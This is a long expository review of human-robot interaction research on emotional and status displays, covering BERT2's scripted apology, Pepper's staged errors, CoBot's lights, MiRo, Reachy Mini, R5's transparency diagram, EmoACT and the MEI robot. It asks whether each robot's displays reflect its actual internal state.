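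BERT2's sad expression did not track its actual errors. It appeared only after the programmed drop, and the robot's face stayed neutral when its speech recognition unexpectedly failed. On two occasions a participant caught a falling egg, and if C was the robot either time, it would presumably have apologised even though the egg was safe.

### "Did I get the job?"

At the end of its turn, C asked the participant whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. It could understand only "yes" and "no". At least nine people seemed at a loss for an answer, and many tried to qualify their answers. One wrote "emotional blackmail" on his notepad and underlined the second word.

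Another participant told C that it had not got the job. He felt bad about this, and worse "when the face was really sad". But Hamacher and colleagues had not programmed C to react to the answer, and its face had not changed. The scripted display after the dropped egg had led him to see the same sadness in a neutral expression.

The claim that people may lie to spare a robot's feelings rests mainly on one woman's answers. When C asked whether it had the job, she first answered "maybe", which C did not recognise, and then "yes". On the questionnaire afterwards she gave the job to A. She said in her interview that she had felt uncomfortable and could only say yes or no. She may have lied out of kindness, or said yes to end an awkward exchange. She may even have meant it if she had not yet met A, since Hamacher and colleagues varied the order of the candidates and C asked its question whether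 or not the participant had seen them all.

One case can't show how common such lies are, but Hamacher and colleagues give a good reason to find out. A care robot might ask an elderly person whether they have taken their medicine. If the robot's sad face makes the person reluctant to disappoint it, the robot and the nurse who reads its records will get worse information.

### What a grounded regret would need

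Takayama and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that a robot's task software could check the status of each goal and trigger a matching reaction. For BERT2, this would mean detecting the drop, basing the facial expression on that detection, and changing what the robot did next.

Failures are generally hard to detect. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) describes a detector for robot arms that learns only from successful attempts. It learns how pairs of things, such as a gripper and an object, should be related at each stage of a task, and it raises an alarm when a pair that matters at that stage looks unusual. On three real tasks it reached a balanced accuracy of 73.4 percent, against 65.2 percent for the best rival method tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50 percent.

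Suppose that a robot used a detector of this quality to decide when to look sorry, that both shares were 73.4 percent, and that the robot dropped one egg in twenty. The probability that it had dropped an egg, given a sad face, would be

(0.734 × 0.05) / (0.734 × 0.05 + 0.266 × 0.95) ≈ 0.13

About seven in eight apologies would be for eggs that had arrived safely, so the display would be useless despite being grounded. But a dropped egg is an easier case than most, because a pressure sensor in the hand could detect that the egg had left before the robot meant to let go.

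A robot might also try to detect its errors from people's faces. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, tested this with recordings of 240 conversations in which a robot talked about recipes and made deliberate mistakes, such as interrupting. Participants pressed a button whenever they thought the robot had made a mistake. They often noticed an error without showing it. A model trained on their faces did barely better than chance, and human raters who watched the videos caught only about half of the deliberate mistakes.

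Reading people's faces can also make a robot's apology depend on the person's reaction instead of the failure. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, programmed a delivery robot to stop too far from the person it was serving. An AI model then judged the person's emotion from video, and the robot adapted its spoken apology to that judgment. Participants preferred this to a fixed apology. The adapted apology depended on a measurement of the customer's annoyance, so a patient person and an irritable one would hear different apologies for the same mistake.

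An experimenter could test whether a robot's regret is grounded by knocking an egg out of its hand at an unplanned moment to see whether its face changes, and by catching a falling egg to see whether it apologises anyway. BERT2 as programmed would not have changed its face in the first test and would have apologised in the second.

Changed behaviour matters because an apology is partly a claim about future behaviour. *I dont believe you* (2019) uses a definition of apology as a statement that acknowledges "both responsibility and regret", and adds that an apology restores trust through the person's intention to avoid doing the same again. BERT2's move to an open palm looked like a sign of such an intention. But the program would have made the same move whatever happened to the third egg, and nothing about the drop carried over to the next session. A grounded version would keep using the safer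 handover until it had a reason to go back.

A robot loses nothing by apologising, so only the people who hear its apologies can keep them honest. Some evidence suggests that they do this by withdrawing trust. In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that made a promise and then broke it lost significantly more trust than one that had offered a general apology. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley-Michigan, 2023) reports on an experiment in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three mistakes. A maker whose robot keeps dropping eggs therefore can't rely on its sad face for long. But this penalty works only if the same person sees the later failures, and each BERT2 participant saw each candidate drop at most one egg.

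### Pepper's mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction*, a 2026 study in *Science Robotics* by Yigit Topoglu, Frank Krueger and colleagues, seems to point the other way. The team was led from Drexel University in Philadelphia, which describes the study's design in *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*.

Fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with the humanoid robot Pepper. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it said the same words but stayed motionless. A hidden person operated both versions from a script, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study.

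Every man had three interactions with the robot, and each began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or music. He then imagined he was stranded on a desert island and picked the most useful of three objects. Pepper argued for one of the other two. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change his ranking. The researchers counted how often he changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

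Pepper made sense in the first two interactions, but in the last it interrupted, went off topic, gave illogical reasons and asked the man to repeat himself. The operator's script included all of these errors, so Pepper's mistakes were staged, like BERT2's. Its nods and gestures did not depend on whether it was making mistakes.

Trust fell in both groups, and the robot's influence on the men's decisions fell by more than half. The men filled in questionnaires, gave saliva samples to measure the hormone oxytocin, and wore a forehead sensor that tracks blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The expressive Pepper's errors came with more activity in two brain regions, one that helps people infer others' intentions and one that monitors uncertainty and broken expectations. In that group, closer coordination between the regions predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which predicted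 less influence. The researchers did not find this chain with the motionless Pepper.

In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), four of the researchers interpret this as a change in the kind of mistake people perceive, from a malfunction when the robot is motionless to a breach of manners when it is expressive. That is plausible, but the brain data alone don't establish it, because the region that monitors uncertainty might also become more active in a man who was confused by a lively robot talking nonsense. The researchers describe the chain as exploratory, and it is based on data from about 25 men.

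Accounts of the study disagree about whether the expressive robot lost more trust. Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged trust and influence "whether or not the robot was expressive", despite their headline, and Drexel University reports a sharp drop for both versions. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust fell faster and further with the expressive version. Expressiveness does not seem to have protected trust in Pepper, but it is less clear whether it made the loss greater.

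The errors also always came last. A participant who had already argued with a robot about desert islands twice might have followed its advice less the next time even if its reasons had been good. Both groups had the same sequence, so this can't explain differences between the two versions of Pepper, but it could account for some of the lost influence.

### How far the results conflict

Both experiments found that errors reduced trust. BERT B, which dropped an egg in silence, scored lower than BERT A, and participants' trust in both Peppers fell when the robots began to talk nonsense. The experiments differ on whether expressiveness helps, but on that question they tested different things.

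Both Peppers spoke the same words, so the comparison isolates gestures, nods and gaze. BERT B and C differed in speech as well as expression, and C's advantage may have come mostly from talking. Pepper's gestures were unrelated to its mistakes, which it never acknowledged, whereas C apologised within moments and then handed over the egg. Ayaz and colleagues still want to test apology. Responding to a failure might help a robot a good deal, even if being lively all the time does not.

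Hamacher and colleagues also tested men and women whose ages spanned fifty years, whereas the Drexel team tested only young men. Men and women reacted differently to the stressed robot voice in Scheutz's study, so the Pepper result may not hold for women. However, Hamacher and colleagues tested only 21 people and used a single dropped egg.

The experiments agree more than their main findings suggest, because the people who met BERT C also treated it socially. They felt sympathy when it dropped the egg, an accident that could happen to anyone, and guilt when they turned it down. Treating a robot socially could also make people irritated when it keeps interrupting, because interrupting is rude.

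*We find faulty robots more likeable*, a 2017 World Economic Forum article, describes an experiment in which people liked a robot that made mistakes more than a flawless one, and did not rate it as significantly less intelligent. A mistake can therefore make people like a robot more even when it gives them no reason to trust it more.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* also distinguishes accidents from choices. In the study, a virtual human or a robot led people along a route and failed to warn them of a hazard. When it explained that it had not detected the threat, the explanation repaired every aspect of its trustworthiness. When it said it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk, people recovered their belief in its ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. A company that designs its robot to take such risks therefore has a reason to make it claim an error and look sorry.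 BERT2's programmers did something similar, though harmless, when they made it drop the egg deliberately and apologise as if it had slipped.

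## Status lights and expressive movement: what users can decode

CoBot, a service robot at Carnegie Mellon University, has a display that depends on its software's record of what it is doing, whereas Pepper's nods and BERT2's sad face did not depend on anything those robots had detected. CoBot guides visitors to offices and carries items between floors. It has a screen and a voice, but people at the far end of a corridor can't read the screen, and a spoken sentence is over in seconds. Baraka and Veloso (2020), in *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, therefore fitted it with strips of coloured lights, which stay on and are visible from a distance. They did not try to make the lights look emotional.

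### How a state becomes a light

CoBot's software already keeps variables such as its location, its current task, its battery percentage, the condition of its sensors and motors, and whether something is blocking its path. Simple rules combine these into states that matter to people:

- blocked = (path blocked) and (task is navigating)
- needs help at an elevator = (task is asking for help) and (location is an elevator)
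- charging = (charger connected)

In some states, the light changes with a number, such as the battery level during charging. Baraka and Veloso sorted the states into three classes and gave each class one light pattern.

| Class | States | Light on the robot's body |
|---|---|---|
| Making progress | escorting a person, charging | a green bar that climbs as the trip or the charge advances |
| Interrupted | blocked by an obstacle, stopped by a user, faulty part | a red pulse every 1.5 seconds, quick to brighten and slow to fade |
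| Waiting for a person | needs help at an elevator, needs loading, needs someone to confirm a delivery | a slow blue pulse every 2 seconds |

At 60 percent charge, about 55 of the 91 lights on the body would be green. If several states hold at once, the strip shows the one with the highest rank. Being blocked ranks above needing an elevator, which ranks above escorting someone.

These displays are grounded, but they leave out a lot. CoBot shows its battery level only while it is plugged in, so someone who meets it in a corridor can't tell that it is about to run out. The red pulse looks the same to a passer-by whether a person is in the way or a sensor has failed, and stepping aside helps only in the first case. Baraka and Veloso accept this because the screen or the voice can give the reason. A second strip around the base signals turns and speed. Red on that strip means that CoBot is moving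 fast, whereas red on the body means that it can't move.

A grounded display also needs a correct rule. The paper's rule for a faulty part looks for a 1 in lists where 1 means "normal", so it would report a fault whenever any part was working. This is presumably a writing error in the paper, since CoBot ran with the lights for more than a year.

### What people made of the lights

To choose the patterns, Baraka and Veloso showed videos to 38 people with expertise in robotics, engineering or design. The experts knew what the robot was doing in each video and picked the pattern, speed and colour that suited it best. They clearly preferred the climbing bar for progress. Their preference for the red pulse was weaker (p = 0.09), although 53 percent chose red to show that the robot was blocked. The most popular colours for the progress bar were green on a red background. People who met the robot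 in the building found this confusing because red already meant that it was blocked, so Baraka and Veloso changed the background to a faint dark blue.

Strangers are a better test because they don't know what the robot is doing. *Enhancing human understanding of a mobile robot's state and actions* (Baraka, Rosenthal and Veloso, 2016) first reports an online study with 42 people, most of whom had little experience of robots. Half watched nine videos of CoBot with its lights on, and half watched the same scenes with the lights off. Actors played the people in the scenes, while CoBot ran its own software. After each video, viewers chose one of four explanations. One question was why CoBot stood still after a person took a coffee from it. The right answer was that it was waiting for the person to confirm the delivery, and one wrong answer was that its battery was low.

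Viewers who saw the lights chose correctly 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 56.1 percent for those who did not. Guessing would have scored 25 percent. Viewers who saw the lights got almost seven of nine answers right, while those who had only the scene to go on got about five. The lights did not make viewers significantly more confident in their answers.

Baraka and Veloso also tested whether the lights changed what people did. They placed CoBot in front of the elevators on three floors of a computer science building, with a message on its screen asking passers-by to press the "up" button. CoBot's need for help was staged. With the blue pulse on, 17 of 30 people pressed the button, compared with 7 of 30 with the lights off.

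Six of the ten extra helpers were on one floor, where the count was seven against one. On the other two floors together it was ten against six, a gap that could easily be chance. The light's contribution is also unclear, since the screen already displayed instructions. The pulse may have signaled that the robot was waiting, or it may only have made people look at the screen. If it only attracted attention, people would press the button just as often on a robot that pulsed all day, at least until they got tired of it. Showing some passers-by the green progress bar instead would have helped separate the two explanations.

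### Reachy Mini's ten emotions

People have to learn or guess what status lights mean. Emotional movement is supposed to be easier to understand because people already know what a sad creature looks like. Tests of Kismet's faces gave this idea some support, but Kismet could move its eyebrows, eyelids and lips. Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot made by Pollen Robotics and Hugging Face, can express emotion only with a tilting head, a rotating base, antennae and sounds.

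Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, showed 100 adults in the United States and Britain ten clips of the robot, each about ten seconds long. The clips showed preset animations that did not reflect any internal state of the robot. Viewers chose the emotion they thought the robot was portraying from a wheel of 20, or answered "none" or "other". The table gives the percentage who named the intended emotion and the percentage whose choice matched the intended emotion in being pleasant or unpleasant, leaving out the few who answered "none" or "other".

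| Intended emotion | Named it | Right about pleasant or unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 82 | 98 |
| Interest | 62 | 82 |
| Sadness | 55 | 98 |
| Amusement | 43 | 100 |
| Fear | 40 | 50 |
| Joy | 17 | 80 |
| Pleasure | 3 | 16 |
| Shame | 2 | 43 |
| Love | 1 | 24 |
| Disgust | 0 | 67 |
| All ten | 30.5 | 66 |

Matching the exact emotion on a wheel of 20 is hard, and guessing would have scored about 5 percent. Rogel and colleagues point out that people often grasped the general tone when they chose the wrong word. That is true of joy, but most viewers took love and pleasure for something unpleasant, so they did worse than if they had guessed between pleasant and unpleasant.

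All 100 viewers chose a low-energy emotion for the sadness clip, the one that most resembles the battery robot's droop. Yet only 19 placed it in the passive half of a slider from "passive" to "intense". They may have used the slider to rate how strong the feeling seemed. In any case, a designer can't assume that a robot that looks sad also looks short of energy.

Viewers also rated the robot on seven-point scales. Rogel and colleagues found that it seemed more sociable (by 0.50 points) and warmer (by 0.60 points) when it displayed pleasant emotions than when it displayed unpleasant ones. They conclude that its expressions shaped these impressions even when people could not name the emotion. But the differences come from two of the more recognisable clips, amusement and anger, which scored 5.07 and 2.66 for sociability. Without them, the published averages imply that the four remaining pleasant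 emotions and the four remaining unpleasant ones both scored about 4.3 for sociability and about 4.1 for warmth.

On average, the robot seemed moderately warm and sociable whether it was meant to show love or shame, and many participants called it cute or endearing. However, seven out of ten answers about which emotion it was showing were wrong. A company that measured only how much people liked its robot would get good results without learning that people misread its emotions.

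### MiRo's tiredness and boredom

MiRo, the animal-like robot that one person thought was "sick" when it was only switched off, can move its neck, turn its ears, wag or droop its tail, close its eyelids and change the colour of its lights. *The zoomorphic Miro robot's affective expression design and perceived appearance* describes eleven expressions that Ghafurian, Lakatos and Dautenhahn designed for it, based mostly on studies of dogs and partly on rabbits, mice, humans and cartoons. To show tiredness, MiRo lowers its head, nearly closes its eyes and occasionally looks up before lowering its head again.

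In an online study, 116 people watched a video of each of the eleven expressions and could choose as many labels as they liked. They chose the intended label more often than chance for every expression, and it was clearly the most popular label for six of them (happy, sad, excited, surprised, calm and tired). Here too, the expressions did not reflect any internal state of the robot.

"Tired" is the label closest to a low battery, and 86 of the 116 chose it for the tired expression. But 54 also chose it for the bored expression, more than the 48 who chose "bored", mainly because MiRo's head and eyelids drooped in both. Suppose a designer tied the tired expression to the battery and the bored one to an invented need for play, and the two appeared equally often. When someone took MiRo for tired, the chance that its battery was low would be

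86 / (86 + 54) ≈ 0.61

Someone who acted on these readings would fetch the charger unnecessarily about four times in ten, even though both displays worked as designed.

People who were good at recognising emotions in photographs of human faces were also better at recognising MiRo's expressions. People with a stronger tendency to attribute human qualities to animals, machines and nature did worse. Ghafurian and colleagues had expected this because they had modelled most of the expressions on animals. Alternatively, some participants may have carelessly ticked high numbers on the questionnaire and been just as careless with the videos, although the researchers had already removed 31 people who failed attention checks. If the result holds, the people most inclined to treat a robot as a creature with feelings may be worse at telling what its displays mean.

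### Novikova's Lego robot and what it would do next

Novikova's (2016) doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *Designing Emotionally Expressive Behaviour*, makes the most explicit argument for showing a robot's condition through emotion. She argues that people need to understand a robot's hidden internal state to work with it, and that emotional body language can reveal that state, as it does in animals. She argues that they also need to understand its intentions, so she also asked people what the robot would do next.

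Her first robot was made of Lego and could move its neck, hands and eyebrows. People who saw photographs of it agreed little about which emotions it was expressing, so she showed five moving expressions live to 28 visitors at a university open day. She told them only that the robot was exploring an unfamiliar space when it noticed something. For two of the expressions, 68 percent chose the same emotion, "scared" for one and "curious" for the other.

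Novikova measured how far people agreed with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Visitors agreed more on whether the robot was scared than on what it would do next, such as whether it would back away. Kappa measures this agreement: it is 0 when two people give the same answer no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always give the same answer. Kappa was 0.50 for "scared", but the highest value for any prediction of the robot's next action was 0.13, for "move forward". If chance agreement were 30 percent, a kappa of 0.13 would mean that two people agreed 39 percent of the time.

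When asked to describe the robot in their own words, 26 of the 28 participants described an emotion or emotional behaviour. Many attributed it to something they imagined had just happened to the robot, though they had seen only a few movements. One thought it had been "ignored".

Novikova made these expressions by hand, but she also built a control program in which the robot's emotional state determined both its display and its choice of action, which would give people a good reason to predict one from the other. She presents the program as a proof of concept. In later studies that also used a rolling ball robot called Sphero, she found that expressive robots seemed more likeable, alive and intelligent. She also found that the emotion people saw in a robot's movements could outweigh the situation it was in. This makes it harder to show battery charge through movement, because a drooping robot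 might look sad to people even on its charger. CoBot's green bar can stand for either a trip or a battery because people can see whether the robot is going anywhere.

### From "sad" to "plug it in"

The owner of a drooping robot could recognise that it looks sad, know that its battery is low, or know that they should put it on the charger. The experiments so far have measured different parts of this understanding.

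| Study | Named an emotion | Identified the robot's state | Knew how to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBot videos | not tested | yes, from four options | not tested directly |
| CoBot at the elevator | not tested | not tested | yes, by pressing the button |
| Reachy Mini | yes | no state to identify | not tested |
| MiRo | yes | no state to identify | not tested |
| Novikova's Lego robot | yes | not tested | not tested, but people predicted its next move |

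None of the emotion studies in the table asked people what was wrong with the robot or what they would do about it, so their recognition scores can't show whether a display would get a robot charged. Of the 116 people who watched the tired MiRo, 33 called it sad. Mistaking its tiredness for sadness or illness would do no harm if they still put it on its charger.

A more useful experiment would leave a drooping robot in a room with its charger, a ball and a brush, and record which one people picked up. It would also need trials in which the robot drooped for a reason other than low battery, or did not droop at all, to show whether people were responding to the droop or would have picked up the charger anyway.

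### Showing the decision itself

A robot can also show which part of its program is in control, without using an emotion or a code. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tried this with R5, a small tracked robot that roams around looking for people. Its program has six drives, each with a priority and a condition that activates it. "Protect Motors" stops the robot and signals for help when the motors draw too much current, for example because the robot is stuck. "Emergency Avoid" backs it away from a nearby obstacle. "Detect Human" makes it move and flash its lights to get a possible person to step in front of its heat sensor. The others are "Sleep", "Moving So Look" and "Roam".

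R5 wirelessly sends a record of each step of its program, and a screen shows the drives as a diagram in which the active parts light up. *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) reports the first experiment, in which 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5, and about half of them also saw the diagram. All the participants then explained in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher who did not know which video each person had seen marked the answers out of 6.

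In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) repeated the test with 55 adult visitors who watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol. The results were very similar.

| | Robot only | Robot and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Video: accuracy out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Real robot: accuracy out of 6 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Video: said the robot was thinking | 36 percent | 65 percent |
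| Real robot: said the robot was thinking | 46 percent | 56 percent |

The diagram improved understanding substantially in both experiments, though nobody had taught participants how to read it. It is also a grounded display almost by definition, because it reproduces the record of the program that moves the robot. But the average score was only 3.5 out of 6, so many misunderstandings remained. One viewer who had a technical degree and had seen the diagram thought R5 might be about to throw something into a bucket.

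The "Sleep" drive was the hardest to understand. It shuts R5 down for a fixed time to save its battery, and the diagram highlighted the drive each time. Only one of the 23 people who saw the diagram in the video experiment mentioned this when asked why the robot kept stopping. Many thought the question was about R5's brief pauses to look around, so for the science centre, Wortham and colleagues reworded it to mention the lights going out. Six visitors then answered correctly.

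"Sleep" is also a metaphor, and it could mislead people into thinking that R5's battery is low. The sleep drive's priority rises with time, like Kismet's fatigue, regardless of battery charge. R5 then sleeps only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips over it. A label such as "saving battery" would be more informative, and "saving battery (timer)" would be better still.

A screen beside the robot isn't always practical. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had the robot speak its choices aloud instead, and found that this improved understanding about as much as the diagram did.

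Wortham and colleagues had expected people who saw the robot's workings to describe it in fewer human terms. In the video experiment, people who saw the diagram were more likely to say that the robot was thinking (p = 0.05), although they did not rate it as more intelligent. The difference with the real robot was smaller and not significant. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much work it takes to get around a room and were surprised by the number of steps. The video result suggests that even a diagram of boxes can make a machine seem more like a mind, though saying that R5 thinks isn't clearly a mistake, since it does choose between actions.

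### More emotions, more feelings

The emotional displays in EmoACT, a software framework that its developers tested on Pepper, had a larger effect of this kind. Corrao, Nardelli and colleagues (2025), in *EmoACT*, based it on affect control theory, a sociological account in which people feel emotions when others' impressions of them differ from their own sense of who they are. The software describes the robot's fixed identity, and the impression the user seems to have of it, with three numbers from −4 to 4: how good it is (E), how powerful (P) and how active (A). It calculates the robot's emotion as

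emotion E = (impression E − identity E + 1) + δ × (impression A − identity A)

emotion P = (impression P − identity P) − (impression A − identity A)

emotion A = impression A + identity A

The constant δ sets how much a mismatch in activity affects E. Suppose Pepper's identity is (2, 1, 1) and the software estimates that the user sees it as (−2, −1, 1). The activity values match, so the mismatch terms are zero and the emotion is (−3, −2, 2). The software then compares the direction of this vector with the directions of its stored emotions. The similarity is 0.68 for fear and 0.46 for sadness. A match requires at least 0.6, so Pepper looks frightened.

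The software estimates the user's impression from the user's facial expression, gaze and distance from the robot, and from choices the user makes in a story that the user and Pepper tell together. If Pepper offers to go ahead and speak to a stranger in the story and the user refuses, the estimate goes down. Like Kismet's loneliness, Pepper's fear therefore depends on a software variable, not on its battery or motors.

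In two experiments by Corrao and colleagues, each participant told one story with a Pepper robot that showed emotions and another with a version that did not. An experimenter entered the participants' spoken answers by hand. In the first experiment, with 14 people in Sweden, Pepper showed an emotion only after the participant made a choice in the story. Ratings of its capacity for feelings did not improve, and several participants called it frenetic and unnatural. In the second, with 16 researchers and students in Italy, Pepper updated its emotion with every new sentence. Its eyes changed colour, and its body also moved unless it had shown the same emotion in the last 30 seconds.

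In the second experiment, participants agreed more strongly that the emotional Pepper feels pain (p = 0.03), pleasure (p = 0.06) and joy (p = 0.06). This evidence is weak because Corrao and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and counted p-values below 0.1 as significant. A two-tailed test would roughly double these values, leaving none below the usual 0.05 threshold. The comparison between frequent and infrequent displays is also uncertain, because the two groups came from different countries and rated even the unemotional Pepper differently.

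Corrao and colleagues count the higher ratings as a success because they wanted people to see Pepper as a social agent rather than a machine. But of the three ratings, pain had the strongest evidence of an increase, even though Pepper was programmed to show only anger, fear, happiness and sadness. Some participants attributed pain to the robot after watching it slump and change eye colour at plot turns in a detective story or a tale about wizards.

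## Low battery as hunger: Lim and Okuno's robot and the question of feeling

Angelica Lim, a roboticist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, starts from the robot's battery. In Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016), she proposes that a robot has bodily needs much as an infant does, and that its emotions could develop from them. Pepper's fear in EmoACT, by contrast, was unrelated to its battery.

### From a hungry infant to a hot motor

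Lim takes her definition of feeling from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who calls it "the expression of human flourishing or human distress" in mind and body. A newborn cries when it is hungry, wet, too hot or too cold, because these conditions threaten its homeostasis, the bodily balance that keeps it alive. Lim defines flourishing for a robot as "all-systems-go", with the battery, motors and other parts working and a normal temperature. Distress is a low battery, an overheated motor or processor, or noise or light strong enough to overwhelm the sensors.

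The conditions on Lim's list are operational states, unlike Kismet's loneliness, which was an invented need. The comparison with hunger is still loose, because an infant that goes unfed for long enough dies, while a robot with a flat battery works as before once someone charges it.

Damasio's account also allows the mind's picture of the body to be wrong, so a person can feel hot at a normal temperature. A robot with a broken battery gauge would be in a similar position.

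Other researchers had already linked emotions to such conditions. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a 2017 survey, describes a system that Gadanho and Hallam published around 2000. Its "pain" rose with collisions, its "temperature" with heavy motor use and its "restlessness" with lack of progress. Low energy made it sad, collisions made it afraid, and high restlessness made it angry. Gadanho and Hallam wrote these links into the system themselves, whereas Lim wanted a robot to learn from people how to express its distress.

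### How MEI learned

Lim and Hiroshi Okuno, then both at Kyoto University, built a robot called MEI, short for "multimodal emotional intelligence". The version they published in 2015 worked in four steps.

*Developing Robot Emotions through Interaction with Caregivers* (Lim and Okuno, 2015) starts with the robot's physical state. Distress means low battery or excessive motor heat, and flourishing means homeostasis.

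The second step is to rate that state as good or bad. In people, a brain region called the insula monitors heat, pain, muscle ache and the state of the internal organs, and Damasio and others think it helps turn these signals into good or bad feelings. MEI's "artificial insula" is software that does a similar job with measurements of the robot's body, rating both a low battery and a hot motor as bad.

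In the third step, mirroring, MEI matches its voice and movement in real time to those of the person talking to it. If a caregiver says "poor robot" slowly and sorrowfully, MEI slows down too. Lim and Okuno (2014), in *The MEI Robot*, describe such vocal patterns by their speed, intensity, irregularity and extent. Walks and gestures also have these qualities, so the robot can transfer a pattern from a voice to its legs and arms.

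In the fourth step, the robot learns from tone of voice. Adults speak to babies in an exaggerated, musical way called motherese. MEI's caregivers used it to comfort the robot when it was distressed and to praise it when it was flourishing, and the robot associated each tone with its state at the time. The 2014 version used a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes a group of examples with overlapping bell curves.

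A simplified case with one quality, speed, shows how this works. Suppose comforting voices have an average speed of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, praising voices have an average of 0.8, and both have a standard deviation of 0.15. A new voice with a speed of 0.3 is 0.67 standard deviations from the comforting average and 3.33 from the praising one. The two bell curves then differ in height at that point by a factor of

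exp(½ × (3.33² − 0.67²)) ≈ 207

The robot would therefore associate the voice with distress. It can use the same pattern to express its own distress by speaking and moving slowly.

Lim wanted this process to resemble an infant's development, but MEI copied its caregivers, whereas when a human parent and baby make matching expressions, the parent has copied the baby about four times out of five.

### What the tests measured

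After training, MEI associated new happy voices with flourishing 90 percent of the time and new sad voices with distress 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The robot was trained only on motherese, but what it learned carried over to adult emotions. A version trained on the tone people use to get a baby's attention could also recognise frightened adult voices.

These scores measure how well MEI classified people's voices, not how well people understood MEI. MEI learned to link sad voices with distress from its caregivers, who comforted it when something was wrong with it. If they had cheered at every low battery, it would have learned to link happy voices with distress, perhaps just as reliably.

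In the 2014 experiments, people judged MEI's own expressions as it spoke, gestured and walked. Lim and Okuno found that the robot reliably conveyed happiness and sadness, although its model had learned only from voices. The same model could recognise fear in the way people walked, but Lim and Okuno do not list fear among the emotions that MEI reliably expressed.

### One bad feeling for several faults

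In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Nilay Yalçin (2026) explain what an artificial insula would change. An engineer could wire a low-battery signal directly to a blinking red light. If that signal went to the insula instead, along with a signal that the robot was stuck, either problem would trigger the same light.

This makes the light ambiguous, like CoBot's red pulse. A baby's cry is also ambiguous, and parents respond by trying a feed, a clean nappy and a blanket in turn. But a central value covers more faults. If the insula registered any departure from working order, a robot could show distress about a worn bearing even if nobody had listed that fault in advance.

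Lim and Yalçin also suggest that a display can help the robot cope. A robot vacuum cleaner could lower its top speed when its battery runs low, much as a tired dog lies down to save energy. A slowdown is harder to fake than a droop because it delays the robot's work. A delivery robot that slows from 1 metre per second to 0.5 takes 200 seconds instead of 100 to travel a 100-metre corridor. That may be sensible on a low battery, but it wastes the company's time on a full one. A robot pet has no deliveries to make, so its maker could fake a slowdown without losing anything.

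### Why a lookup table might fall short

Lim and Yalçin point out that a Roomba already returns to its charger when it runs low, yet people don't readily think it has feelings. They ask what separates a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about it. They think that adding a table that matches each bad state to a behaviour would "presumably" not be enough, even if the table ran through an artificial insula.

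They support this by comparing emotions to castles. A theme park castle may have convincing towers and parapets, but it would seem more authentic if skilled artisans had built it with techniques like those of the 18th century. On this view, authentic emotion also needs both the right features and the right origin. People's emotions originate in a childhood spent among caregivers, so a robot should learn its emotions in a similar way.

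Lim and Yalçin give a further reason based on empathy: a person may doubt that a robot understands a feeling it has never had. Animal research gives this some support. Rodents freeze when they see another animal receive an electric shock, but only if they have been shocked themselves.

The castle comparison is less persuasive about whether a robot feels bad. Origin matters for castles because people value them partly as relics of the past, but whether a robot feels bad now seems to depend on its present workings. Suppose an engineer copies MEI's trained model into a second, identical robot. Both robots would respond to a low battery in the same way, but only one would have had caregivers. Lim and Yalçin note that robots can build on one another's learning, and they allow that the necessary experience might be "collectively shared", which suggests that they would accept the copy. In that case,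 a robot could acquire the necessary experience in a few seconds, without caregivers of its own.

Training also doesn't remove the table. After MEI finishes learning, an engineer could print its patterns as two rows, one for flourishing and one for distress. The entries would come from caregivers instead of a programmer, but the robot would use them in the same way.

Lim and Yalçin write cautiously that a robot that learns its emotions socially "may be perceived" as having a greater capacity for feeling. If that is the only effect, learning emotions this way makes the robot more convincing without changing what it feels, which is a reason to be more careful with its displays.

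Matthias Scheutz, whose team built the robot with the frightened voice, has a more practical objection to tables. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, he argues that rules connecting perceptions directly to actions cannot cover every situation, so the robot's behaviour will eventually confuse or upset people. An engineer can test that claim by putting the robot in a situation its rules don't cover. A central value for the robot's condition might help there, whether or not the robot went through a childhood-like period of learning.

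### Comforted robots and scolded robots

In her Robohub essay, Lim reports that her robots' displays of distress depended on how their caregivers had responded to their earlier distress. A robot whose caregiver comforted it later expressed distress with a slow voice and slow movements, much like sadness, while one whose caregiver scolded it used the intense, aggressive patterns of anger.

Both displays are grounded, but they differ because of the caregivers' tempers, not the battery. Suppose people comforted 70 percent of these robots and scolded the rest. A visitor who fetched a charger only for robots that looked sad would miss three low batteries in ten, and might think the other robots were annoyed with them. If a designer had given every robot the same droop, the visitor could have learned that one sign and recognized a low battery in any of them.

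A learned display might be easier for the robot's own household to read. Lim cites research in which Asian Canadians preferred smiles of 20 to 60 percent intensity, while European Canadians preferred 80 to 100 percent. A robot that learned from its owners would pick up their manner of expression, which would help them recognise its distress, though the display would not track the battery any better. Makers could get much of the same benefit by letting owners choose how expressive the robot should be.

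The developmental requirement therefore makes a robot's display more like ours, including the parts we might not want to pass on, but not more accurate.

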